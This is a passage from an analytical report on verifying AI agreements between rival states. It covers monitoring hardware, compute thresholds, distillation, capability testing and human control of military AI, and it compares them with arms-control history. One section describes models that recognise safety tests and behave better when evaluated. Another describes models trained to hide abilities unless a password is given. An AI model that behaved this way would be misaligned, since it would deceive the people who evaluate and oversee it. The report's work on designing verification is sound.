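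Joint construction lets both sides examine every part of the design, but either could still swap in a rigged device before the inspection. One remedy is to build many identical copies. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take others home to dismantle. They may take only unused copies, because a device that has measured a warhead might have stored some of the warhead's secrets. The odds of catching a rigged copy are the same as in Aumann and Lindell's procedure with scrambled computations.

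A data centre with 250,000 chips in units of 250 would need 1,000 monitors, one for each unit. The prover's country could make 1,300, and the verifier could pick 300 at random to destroy, leaving 1,000 to install. To hide a training run on 10,000 chips, the prover would have to rig at least 40 monitors. The chance that none of those 40 would be among the 300 destroyed is less than one in 10,000.

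The same sample gives the prover much less protection when the verifier's country makes the monitors. A single rigged monitor in the right place might be enough to steal a model, and a prover that destroyed 300 of the 1,300 monitors to inspect them would have only a 23% chance of finding it. The prover therefore has to limit what any monitor can send, as Cankaya does with splitters. In both cases, the examiners must also recognise a rigged device when they take it apart, which is realistic for a simple circuit but not yet for an advanced chip.

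A data centre monitor also stays in the prover's building for months, whereas a warhead measurement can be over quickly, with both sides watching. Cankaya therefore proposes monitoring who enters, which devices they touch and whether anyone moves the cables. The verifier's sensors would listen for suspicious radio and sound signals, but could send out nothing except an alarm. Tamper-evident seals would help, but Cankaya wouldn't rely on them alone. The inspectors would come from varied backgrounds and watch each other, since a rival might bribe or threaten one of them.

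### Duplicate devices and neutral data centres

Both governments have to be sure that a jointly built device has no hidden flaw. If each side builds its own, it has to trust only that device. Cankaya's cross-checking of hashes takes the second approach, using taps from separate supply chains.

Nobody can reprogram the taps' circuits, which leaves an attacker little to exploit. If a prover disabled the verifier's tap, the verifier would notice because the hashes would stop arriving. To avoid detection, the prover would have to make the tap produce false hashes that still passed the check when the verifier later asked for the matching data.

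Duplicates seem the better fit for AI because they avoid the unsolved problem of proving that a rival's chip is clean. But any mismatch between two devices raises the attribution problem again, and each government needs a trustworthy domestic supply of chips. A domestic supply is feasible for simple taps, which don't need the most advanced factories, but harder for the powerful computers that re-run a model. Countries without a chip industry would have to trust another country's.

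A neutral data centre would rely on control of the building. The Board suggests that the parties could build and guard one together, then use it for their most sensitive computations. For example, a developer could bring in a model, and both sides could watch the tests without either being able to take the weights away. Baker and colleagues describe a smaller version, in which both sides physically secure compact groups of computers and use them only for checking.

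Joint guards at a neutral data centre would make physical attacks on the chips much harder, and those are the attacks secure enclaves resist least well. But the chips could still be tampered with during manufacture, so the parties would also need random selection or duplicate machines there. The owner would have to send its model to the data centre, which Cankaya's design forbids. A neutral data centre can also verify only the work done inside it. It could show that a model passed a test, but the owner's other data centres would still need monitors.

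### How long it would take

Optimists are mostly counting on devices that engineers can attach to existing chips. Harack and colleagues think this might take several months. Cankaya gives weeks or months as a design requirement, not a forecast. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and outlined a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they don't consider the technical layers ready.

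New chips with sophisticated built-in features would take longer, and the Board expects them to need a few years to reach enough of the world's computing. It suggests starting with cryptographic audit trails and companies' own reports. Some experts told the Board that hardware checks between rival states were impossible. Cankaya's rule about foreign chips gives that view some support for the AI chips themselves, but not for simple taps that each side makes at home.

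Even a successful secure chip would leave the old ones in use. If manufacturers sold only secure chips from some future date, and the world's stock doubled every year, seven eighths of all chips would be secure after three years. But the remaining eighth would be as large as the entire stock on the starting date. Today's stock already exceeds 20 million chips, and the example training run needs only 10,000. The parties would have to retire the old chips or attach monitors to them.

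Each government would also want time to attack the equipment in its own laboratories before relying on it, and both would then have to agree on how to fix any flaws. American export tracking doesn't need that agreement, and it could become compulsory a year after the bill becomes law if Congress keeps the deadline in the March text. The first widely used monitoring hardware may therefore report only to the US government.

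## What computing records cannot show about capability, safety tests and military use

If the monitoring hardware worked perfectly and both governments trusted it, each would know how many operations every declared training run took. That number is only a rough guide to what the trained model can do, and governments worry about capabilities such as breaking into the computers that run a power grid.

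Training compute is becoming a rougher guide to a model's capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in December that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic had promised to declare every training run above 10^26 operations, it could have kept that promise without declaring most of those models.

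凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on Kaplan's figures, reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same threshold to define frontier models. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10^25. The article also reports Kaplan's view that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without a single run above 10^26. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and later stages of training all use a lot of it. A count of all the chips in a country would therefore still indicate how much research it can do, even if the size of any one run indicates little.

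Users of the forum LessWrong disagree about how much this damages agreements based on computing. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls it really bad news for most of them. It argues that Plan A could safely publish better training methods because the two countries would be monitoring every group of chips large enough to use them, and that this may no longer be true. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, so the strongest ones may have needed more computing. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods could cut this to about 10^26. Even if that is right, a little more progress would take such a model below the threshold.

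### How fast a threshold loses its meaning

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this progress has been. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, then related each model's score to the size of its training run:

C = k × ln F + b

C is the capability score and F is the number of operations. The constant k measures how much extra computing raises the score, and b measures the quality of the training methods. In Meta's Llama families, whose models differ in size but share a training method, k averages 0.168. Among the best models of each period, b rose by about 0.297 a year. That raises the score as much as multiplying the operations by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, so each year developers needed only about a sixth as many operations to reach a given score.

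If the trend holds for two more years, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations will take 1/36 as many, or about 2.8 × 10^24. The earlier example used 10,000 H100s for 289 days. After those two years, about 280 H100s, which would fit in three shipping containers, could produce an equally capable model in the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten find that detection already gets much worse below 10,000 chips.

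The estimate of six is very uncertain, mainly because k differs between the Llama families.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Operations needed after two years | H100s needed to finish in 289 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low end of the range | 10^26 | 10,000 |
| 4 times | Llama 2 models alone | 6 × 10^24 | 625 |
| 6 times | Central estimate | 2.8 × 10^24 | 280 |
| 20 times | Llama 3.1 models alone | 2.5 × 10^23 | 25 |
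| 50 times | High end of the range | 4 × 10^22 | 4 |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. They also assume that better methods help small and large runs equally. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains why that may be wrong. Many improvements do little in small runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A cheat with a few hundred chips might therefore gain less than the average. If the gain over two years were only tenfold at that scale, the cheat would need 1,000 chips.

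Recent evidence points towards faster progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first and usually longest stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But improvement in its models' scores on ability tests hasn't sped up by as much, and researchers don't agree on why, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

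Governments could lower the threshold every year to keep up. At the central estimate, they would have to cut it from 10^26 to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. With each cut, the rules would cover more ordinary research and more small data centres. Starting with a lower limit would only delay the problem. A limit of 10^24, as in MIRI's draft treaty, would permit models as capable as today's 10^26-operation models after about two years and seven months. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be less of a problem for tracking individual chips, because the verifier has to monitor each chip anyway.

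States could also try to slow research into better methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that if an agreement restricts training but not research, developers would keep discovering better methods without using them, and someone could leak or steal the methods. A country that left the agreement could use them all at once and quickly make up the lost time. But limits on research would be harder to check than limits on training, because research takes relatively few chips.

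How much this matters depends on the agreement's purpose. If two governments only want warning of a rival's unusually large runs, a project with 280 chips is less worrying, because a project with 100,000 chips and the same methods would stay well ahead of it. If they want to keep everyone from building a model that can design a dangerous virus, the existence of better models elsewhere doesn't make the smaller project less worrying.

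### Ability gained after pretraining

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers to problems. This can make the model much more capable. Kaplan's article compares OpenAI's published loss figures with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
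|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The comparison is rough because the models weren't all tested in the same configuration. Still, a rule that banned models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from the loss figures that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from training after this first stage and from the shift to models that reason at length.

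An agreement can also count the operations used in reinforcement learning, and Anthropic says its figures include them. But inspectors may find reinforcement learning harder to recognise than pretraining. Because much of it consists of a model writing answers, it looks like serving customers, and slow connections between groups of chips would probably hinder it less than pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with more reinforcement learning.

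A model can also do more when it runs for longer, because it can reason through a problem in more steps or make more attempts. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of finding a way into a certain computer system on each attempt. If it makes 1,000 independent attempts and can tell when one succeeds, it has about a 99% chance of finding a way in. The model's training record would be the same whether the model's owner let it try once or 1,000 times.

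Counting operations also understates how fast the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, is growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put that growth at 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity. An agreement that limited only training would not restrict the running of agents. Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining but accept that governments may eventually have to control inference and the later stages of training too.

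OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss figures to support a different kind of limit, in which developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. This limit would be based on the result of pretraining, however few operations it took. However, a developer could deliberately make its loss look worse. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z, which would get the worst possible score on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable. They think competent auditors would catch such an obvious trick and perhaps subtler ones. But the auditors would have to read the training code and data, which are among the things a state most wants to hide from its rival.

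Kaplan prefers to include scores on tests of ability, partly because companies have a commercial reason not to spoil them. Customers pay for a capable model, not for a low pretraining loss. A secret military model has no customers, so this safeguard is much weaker between rival states.

### Learning from a rival's model

A developer can use even fewer operations through distillation, which means sending many questions to another company's stronger model and training its own model on the answers. The developer's training run may be small even though the result depends partly on the other company's large one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the stronger model's contribution would distort it.

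On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. An unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

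Part of this dispute is about what companies should be allowed to do, which no inspection can settle, and the factual part would take several kinds of evidence. An American company can search its own logs for accounts that asked suspiciously many questions, but the people behind them may have used false names or resellers. Only the Chinese developer's records could show whether the answers went into its training data. Inspectors with those records would still have to work out where each text came from, which is hard because a lot of text on the internet now comes from language models. To measure how much the answers had helped, someone would have to train the model again without them.

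An operation count would not settle any of these questions. If a Chinese company declared a run of 10^25 operations and inspectors confirmed the figure by repeating parts of the run, the American accusation could still be true. An agreement could require developers to declare every outside model whose answers they had used, but a company that had used none would have no simple way to prove it.

### How a test result could convince a rival

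Governments could instead test what a model can do. Suppose country A says its new model can't help a beginner make a nerve agent, and offers to let country B test that claim with its own questions. B has to know that it is testing the model A really uses, A has to keep the weights private, and A must not see the questions in advance.

A would commit to one model before the test by giving B a hash of the weights, standing instructions and safety filters. A secure enclave could then confirm that the files inside it matched the hash. Scher and Thiergart also propose checking that the same code and weights are in use after the test. B could sample jobs at A's declared data centres and re-run them with the files it had tested. Customers of the nine companies in *Silent Updates* had no such check. Re-running jobs wouldn't reveal a different model at an undeclared site.

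B would encrypt its questions so that only the enclave could open them. If A saw them before the test, it could train the model to give harmless answers to them and leave the dangerous ability intact. A good set of questions about nerve agents would also reveal some of what B's chemists know. After the test, B should probably assume that A may have learned the questions, and write new ones for the next model.

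The enclave would release only the score, but a state might be able to break into an enclave on existing chips. A zero-knowledge proof of the score would avoid that problem, but Baker and colleagues estimate very roughly that proving a model's output takes 500,000 times as much computing as producing it. This might still be practical for a test, because tests are small. Proving 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each from a model with 13 billion parameters would take 1,000 older Nvidia chips four or five days. Proofs for a frontier model would take much longer.

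The two sides would also have to agree on the test conditions. Ho and colleagues point out that scores often depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, the software around the model and how much computing the model may use to answer. A could truthfully report that its model failed a test with one attempt and no internet access, but B would want to know how it did with 1,000 attempts and the tools a real attacker would have.

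Testing a safety claim also takes many questions. If a model refuses all 300 dangerous requests in a random sample, B can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than about 1% of such requests. To lower that limit to one in a million, B would need about three million refusals in a row, and it would still learn nothing about kinds of request it hadn't thought to include.

Showing that a model lacks an ability also requires a test that is hard enough. If the model answers every question correctly, its limit is beyond what the test measures. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests measuring models on problems that nobody has solved. This might help in mathematics, where others can check a solution. For a weapon, checking a solution might require a dangerous experiment that neither side wants to carry out or describe to the other.

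Scher and Thiergart mention another possibility, an AI system that both sides trust to examine the model and report only its conclusion. It could judge properties that are hard to reduce to a fixed list of questions. But the two governments would need an evaluator that neither could secretly influence, which depends on technology that doesn't exist yet.

### A model that knows it is being tested

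Even if the test is secure and both sides report the result honestly, the model may behave differently outside the test. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model can recognize a test from small inconsistencies, such as a simulated tool that returns unrealistic data, and may then give the answers evaluators expect.

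Monitoring models in use could catch some of what tests miss, but several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute.

Anthropic's own figures show why a good test result is hard to interpret when a model can tell it is being tested. In automated audits of four Claude models, the larger models misbehaved less, according to 凤凰网. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19 and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67, where lower is better. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. Kaplan treats the evidence as preliminary because that awareness may partly explain the model's better behaviour.

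Suppose a model behaves badly in 2% of real situations, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Evaluators would expect to see two failures in 1,000 tests, compared with 20 if the model couldn't recognise tests. B would then underestimate the rate of bad behaviour tenfold, even if both governments watched every step of the testing and agreed on the count.

The precautions that make a test secure may make it easier for a model to recognise as a test. A sealed room has no live internet connection or real customers, and secret questions about nerve agents don't resemble ordinary work. B could instead replay real requests that its network taps had recorded. These would look ordinary, but they would rarely include the unusual situations B most wants to examine, and A would have to allow its customers' data into the test.

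A could also hide an ability deliberately. It might train the model to fail at chemistry unless the prompt contained a password. The weights would match the hash, the questions would stay secret, and the model would really have earned its low score. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors counter deliberate concealment with a short extra round of training meant to bring out hidden abilities. For a rival state's model, this would have to happen inside the secure enclave, and A would have to trust B's training program with its weights. If the training failed to bring out the ability, B still couldn't be sure the model lacked it.

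Safety tests may not include the most important model. Anthropic's figures cover three unreleased internal models, the latest of which, from November, scored 186.3 on the company's index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised that independent evaluators working inside the company will get access similar to an employee's, so that they can test such models. That could help an American regulator, but a Chinese government that tested only the released model would learn very little about the one Anthropic was using for its own research.

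### Who decides to use force

Whether a claim about military use is true depends on what officers do as well as what machines compute. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, Bessent described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

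The first promise might cover a drone that chooses its own route, while the second might cover only the order to begin an attack. Under either one, it is unclear whether a human must approve the action or only supervise it. Bessent mentioned other safeguards but didn't describe any way to check them.

Suppose state A has a missile battery whose AI identifies ships, ranks them as targets and recommends when to fire. A says an officer approves every launch. Deciding whether to fire takes very little computing, so software could do it on a few chips inside the battery, and a national account of training runs would not reveal this. Even if the model had been trained in a declared data centre, the records there wouldn't show who could authorise a launch.

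B could ask to inspect the battery's software and might find that the program waits for the officer's approval. But as soon as the inspectors left, a technician could install a version that doesn't wait. The change might be a single setting. Adding launchers takes much longer, and satellites may detect them.

Attestation could in principle report any change to the software. But A would hardly accept a device that reported to its rival when a missile battery restarted or received an update, since that could reveal how ready it was to fight. Armed forces also have good reasons to change software quickly, especially during a war. A physical switch that an officer must close before the missile can fire would be easier to inspect, and a software update couldn't alter it, though someone could still rewire it later.

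Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. For example, a military model might refuse to order a strike without valid human authorisation. But its owner has the weights and could retrain it or replace it with another model.

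Without a way to prevent changes to the software, governments could look for evidence that people really make the decisions. One option is to log every use of force, recording what the AI recommended, what the officer saw, who approved the action and when. State A would keep each record secret but immediately send state B a hash of it. If B later questioned a strike, A could disclose that one record, and B could use the hash to check that nobody had rewritten it.

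B could also look for missing records, because it would usually know when missiles had hit its own forces. A strike without a matching hash would suggest that A had bypassed the log. To avoid revealing how busy its forces were, A could send a hash every minute, using dummy records when nothing had happened. But even a complete log could contain false entries, such as an approval that a machine had entered with an officer's code, and B would get all this evidence only after the attack that the promise was meant to prevent.

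Logs might also show that human approval had become a formality. If one officer approved 400 targets in an hour, each decision took nine seconds on average. Under Bessent's wording, a human would still have been involved in every decision. An agreement meant to ensure real judgement would have to specify how much time and information the officer needs, and whether the officer can in practice refuse a recommendation.

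Military exercises could show some of what computing records cannot. Observers from state B could watch how state A's officers deal with a false target, what happens when they reject the AI's advice, and whether the system fires on its own after losing contact with headquarters. This would be better evidence than a written promise, because the crews would have to carry out the procedure in front of observers looking for mistakes. However, A could still rehearse for the visit and keep a different mode for wartime. A would also worry about B learning its tactics, so the exercises it was willing to show might be the least informative ones.

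The two governments could also exchange their military doctrine, meaning the rules and methods their forces train to follow. Each would say which decisions count as major, which officers may approve them, and what the AI may do if communications fail. A could show B false rules, but many of A's officers would need to know the real ones, and a spy or defector might reveal them. B's intelligence agencies could also compare A's documents with intercepted orders and observers' reports from exercises. That would be weak evidence about any one battery on a particular night, but somewhat better evidence about what A's armed forces as a whole were preparing to do.

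## What arms control shows about voluntary and binding checks

For more than sixty years, governments have had to judge each other's promises about weapons from incomplete evidence, sometimes with inspectors on site and sometimes with only the promise itself. Their experience is relevant to two disputes about AI: whether voluntary measures can work between rivals, and how much certainty a government needs before it will sign an agreement.

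### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. It has 189 parties but no inspectors, and only a small support unit in Geneva.

The Soviet Union was already violating the Biological Weapons Convention when it took effect, even though it was one of three governments with formal duties in administering it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the secret Soviet programme, Biopreparat, in one of five case studies meant to inform AI agreements. Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people between 1973 and 1991. It produced huge quantities of anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus, and prepared some of these agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik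 defected to Britain in 1989 and Ken Alibek to the United States in 1992.

Biopreparat's large workforce kept its secret for many years, which gives reason to doubt that insiders will expose a secret AI project. In an earlier example, each person had a 0.5% chance of reporting the project in a given year, so a project with 200 staff had a 63% chance of exposure that year. If Biopreparat had 50,000 staff throughout, one defector in 16 years is one per 800,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 200 staff would have about a 0.025% chance of exposure each year. AI engineers would probably talk more readily, since most of Biopreparat's staff may have known only their own part of the work, and few Soviet citizens could travel abroad.

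Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly reports since 1987, but Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, continued for four years after the exchange began. The reports now cover laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. According to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), 106 states submitted reports in 2023 and a record 113 did in 2024, so even in the best year two in five parties submitted nothing.

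The head of the support unit told delegates in August 2025 that 35 parties had never sent a report, down from 62 in 2020, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). About 65% of that year's reports were open only to other governments. Those governments don't seem to read them much either. Of roughly 60 national officials who answered a survey, 7% said they regularly looked at other countries' reports, and 59% said they hardly ever or never did. The head of the unit also reminded delegates that the reports are no substitute for verification. Shearer, Potter and colleagues note concerns about the reports' completeness and accuracy in *BWC confidence building measures*. The company questionnaires of the Hiroshima process similarly rely on self-reporting.

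The Biological Weapons Convention has still done some good. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives it a major part of the credit for biological weapons not spreading as widely as many commentators feared. A promise may be enough for a government that doesn't much want the weapon, such as the United States, which had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed. But the promise failed to stop the Soviet Union, which wanted them.

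### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1991 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was technically possible. The experts assessed 21 measures, ranging from reading a country's scientific publications to taking samples and leaving instruments inside its laboratories. In 1993 they concluded that some of these would strengthen the convention. Negotiators then spent more than six years on a protocol that would have created an international organisation to visit declared sites regularly and investigate suspicious ones. They had a 210-page draft by March 2001, but the United States rejected it that July.

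The United States objected that the protocol would catch too little cheating. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said a violator could still hide "significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The United States also objected that inspectors might expose commercial and security secrets. Both objections can be true, as Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict for laboratories where permitted and forbidden work look alike.

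The parties put verification back on the agenda in 2022. CBW Events reports that by late August 2026 they had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of a draft report. But every decision needs consensus, and the United States was questioning whether future checks should be legally binding. The working group's last session was due on 7–11 December. Even if it succeeds, much of what it produces on verification will be a new working group to continue the discussion. Donald Trump had proposed an AI-driven verification system for the convention in September 2025, but the White House released no document explaining it, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed*.

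Export controls offer a second example of voluntary cooperation with a rival. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, member states agree on lists of weapons and sensitive goods whose export they will control. There are no inspections, and each state decides how to apply the lists. Russia, a member, has used its position to block updates, according to Wasil and colleagues. The other members can't expel Russia because the arrangement works by consensus and has no expulsion procedure, so they have set up extra controls outside it.

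### What inspectors found and what they missed

The United States and the Soviet Union first accepted large-scale inspections under the INF Treaty of 1987. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles while the other side's inspectors watched. Inspectors were also stationed permanently outside one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States, based on its own intelligence, accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

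START I, which limited long-range nuclear weapons from 1994, allowed routine inspections and short-notice visits to suspicious sites. A joint commission discussed complaints in private, and Wasil and colleagues report that the two sides settled their disputes there or through other diplomatic channels. New START replaced the earlier arrangements in 2011 and dropped the permanent monitoring of missile factories, perhaps because it was expensive and the two countries trusted each other more by then.

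Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would stay within the treaty's limits anyway. The treaty expired in February 2026, and the two largest nuclear powers now have no binding limits on their arsenals. Russia had offered to keep the limits in place, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

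On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China has little reason to hurry. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts its arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

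The treaty banning chemical weapons has the most demanding inspection rules of any worldwide agreement. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit declared sites, including commercial chemical plants. A member that suspects another can also request a challenge inspection, which can begin on as little as 12 hours' notice. The suspected state can't refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection.

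No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first quarter-century. A government that did would have to reveal some of its intelligence, would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and might face a request for an inspection in return. New START avoided this problem by giving each side a quota of 18 inspections a year, which it could use without accusing the other of anything. Several AI proposals rely on the right to request challenge inspections.

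The OPCW has also struggled to act on violations it has established. Syria joined in 2013 but continued to use chemical weapons. The organisation suspended Syria's rights and privileges in 2021. Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council.

Nuclear safeguards are the closest precedent for the problem of undeclared computing. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mainly checked that the nuclear material at declared sites matched the country's accounts. Iraq passed these checks. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the undeclared work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex the agency had been visiting for years. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the additional protocol, which extends access beyond declared sites, but states can decline to join it.

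An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Defectors, a war and a group of exiles thus exposed three of the largest hidden programmes, and inspectors filled in the details later. Inspectors have done better when they had a declaration to test. In 1992, the IAEA's samples from Yongbyon, in North Korea, showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. If the same holds for AI, re-running recorded jobs may catch a false log, but finding a secret data centre will depend mostly on spies, satellites and informants.

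### Three inspections or seven

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about what inspections were for. According to Allan Krass, writing for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the Americans held that a promise to disarm meant nothing without adequate control, while the Soviets held that verification without disarmament amounted to espionage.

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, but the number of inspections came to represent the whole dispute.

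Some invented figures show how much the choice between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose a country has 50 unexplained tremors a year and one of them is a secret test. Three inspections chosen at random would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. If the country needed five tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 28% with three inspections and 55% with seven. Better instruments could help more than extra inspections. If seismologists could explain all but ten of the tremors, three inspections would have a 30% chance of finding a single test, about twice the chance seven had with 50 unexplained tremors.

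Whether 28% or 55% is enough depends on how much a cheating state would gain from a secret test, how much that test would harm the other side, and whether a government fears a few hidden tests more than it fears foreign inspectors. According to Daley, neither number in 1963 came from a technical expert.

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher wrote her dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), on these arguments. Daley draws on her history to explain why adequate verification is a political judgement with technical limits. Instruments have measurable error rates and fooling them takes resources, so an honest government can't claim whatever certainty it likes. Politicians decide how much risk to accept within those limits.

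A state could try to hide a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which would muffle the tremor. The effect was real, but nobody was sure how hard it would be to dig the cavity, contain the explosion and hide the other signs. Opponents of a test ban assumed it would be easy and treated the possibility as a reason not to sign. Supporters stressed how difficult it was and what a cheat would lose if caught. Experts could narrow this disagreement but could not resolve it.

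The AI equivalent might be a training run secretly split across dozens of small sites. It is unclear how much extra time and money this would take, and an opponent of an agreement could assume it would take almost none. If the two governments had already agreed how large a hidden run they needed to detect, and how quickly, that objection could at least be tested.

A government can also change its standard for verification. In the 1980s the American negotiator Paul Nitze defined effective verification much as UNIDIR's handbook does, as timely detection of any militarily significant violation. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* recounts that during the START talks a few years later, Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. Suppose a country promised to declare every training run above 10^26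 operations, then left out five runs of 1.1 × 10^26. Nitze's standard might not have required the verifier to detect them if none mattered militarily, but Baker's would have required it to notice the pattern.

### Testing the instruments together

The United States and the Soviet Union made more progress on limiting nuclear tests when their scientists measured the same explosions. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States delayed ratifying it, largely because it doubted it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough.

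In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan a month later. They buried a cable near the bomb and recorded how fast the shock wave crushed it, which gave a close estimate of the explosion's power. They could then compare that estimate with readings from distant seismic stations. The experiment led the two governments to sign new verification rules in 1990, less than two years later, that allowed both methods. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, finally took effect that December.

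Governments could do something similar for AI without signing a treaty first. Each could carry out a harmless training run of known size while the other's engineers measured its power use and network traffic and then reran parts of it. Both would learn how reliable the instruments were and how often they raised false alarms. The exercise would be more useful if the host also tried to hide a second run, since an honest demonstration shows little about whether the instruments would catch a determined cheat.

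Detecting tests anywhere in the world took much longer. The Group of Scientific Experts, which included scientists from both sides of the Cold War, began meeting in Geneva in 1976 and held large trials in which countries exchanged seismic data. The comprehensive test-ban treaty of 1996 adopted concepts that the group had spent two decades developing. The treaty has not taken effect, partly because the United States and China have never ratified it. According to the Arms Control Association, American and Chinese officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss an American allegation that China had resumed testing.

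Daley cites the group as evidence that shared testing can come before political agreement, but thinks the same process would be too slow for AI. A training threshold could lose most of its meaning within two years, while scientists were still testing how to enforce it, so he suggests short rounds of testing that begin as separate national or unofficial exercises.

### Did the checks cause the restraint?

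INF and START are weak evidence that good verification makes rivals hold back, because states tend to sign verifiable treaties when they already want restraint. The treaties that exist are therefore a biased sample, and the record omits deals that governments never seriously considered.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The scores depend on, among other things, how many kinds of check each agreement had, how deep inspectors' access went and whether a state could delay a visit. The table lists some of the scores alongside what later happened.

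| Agreement | Verification score | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
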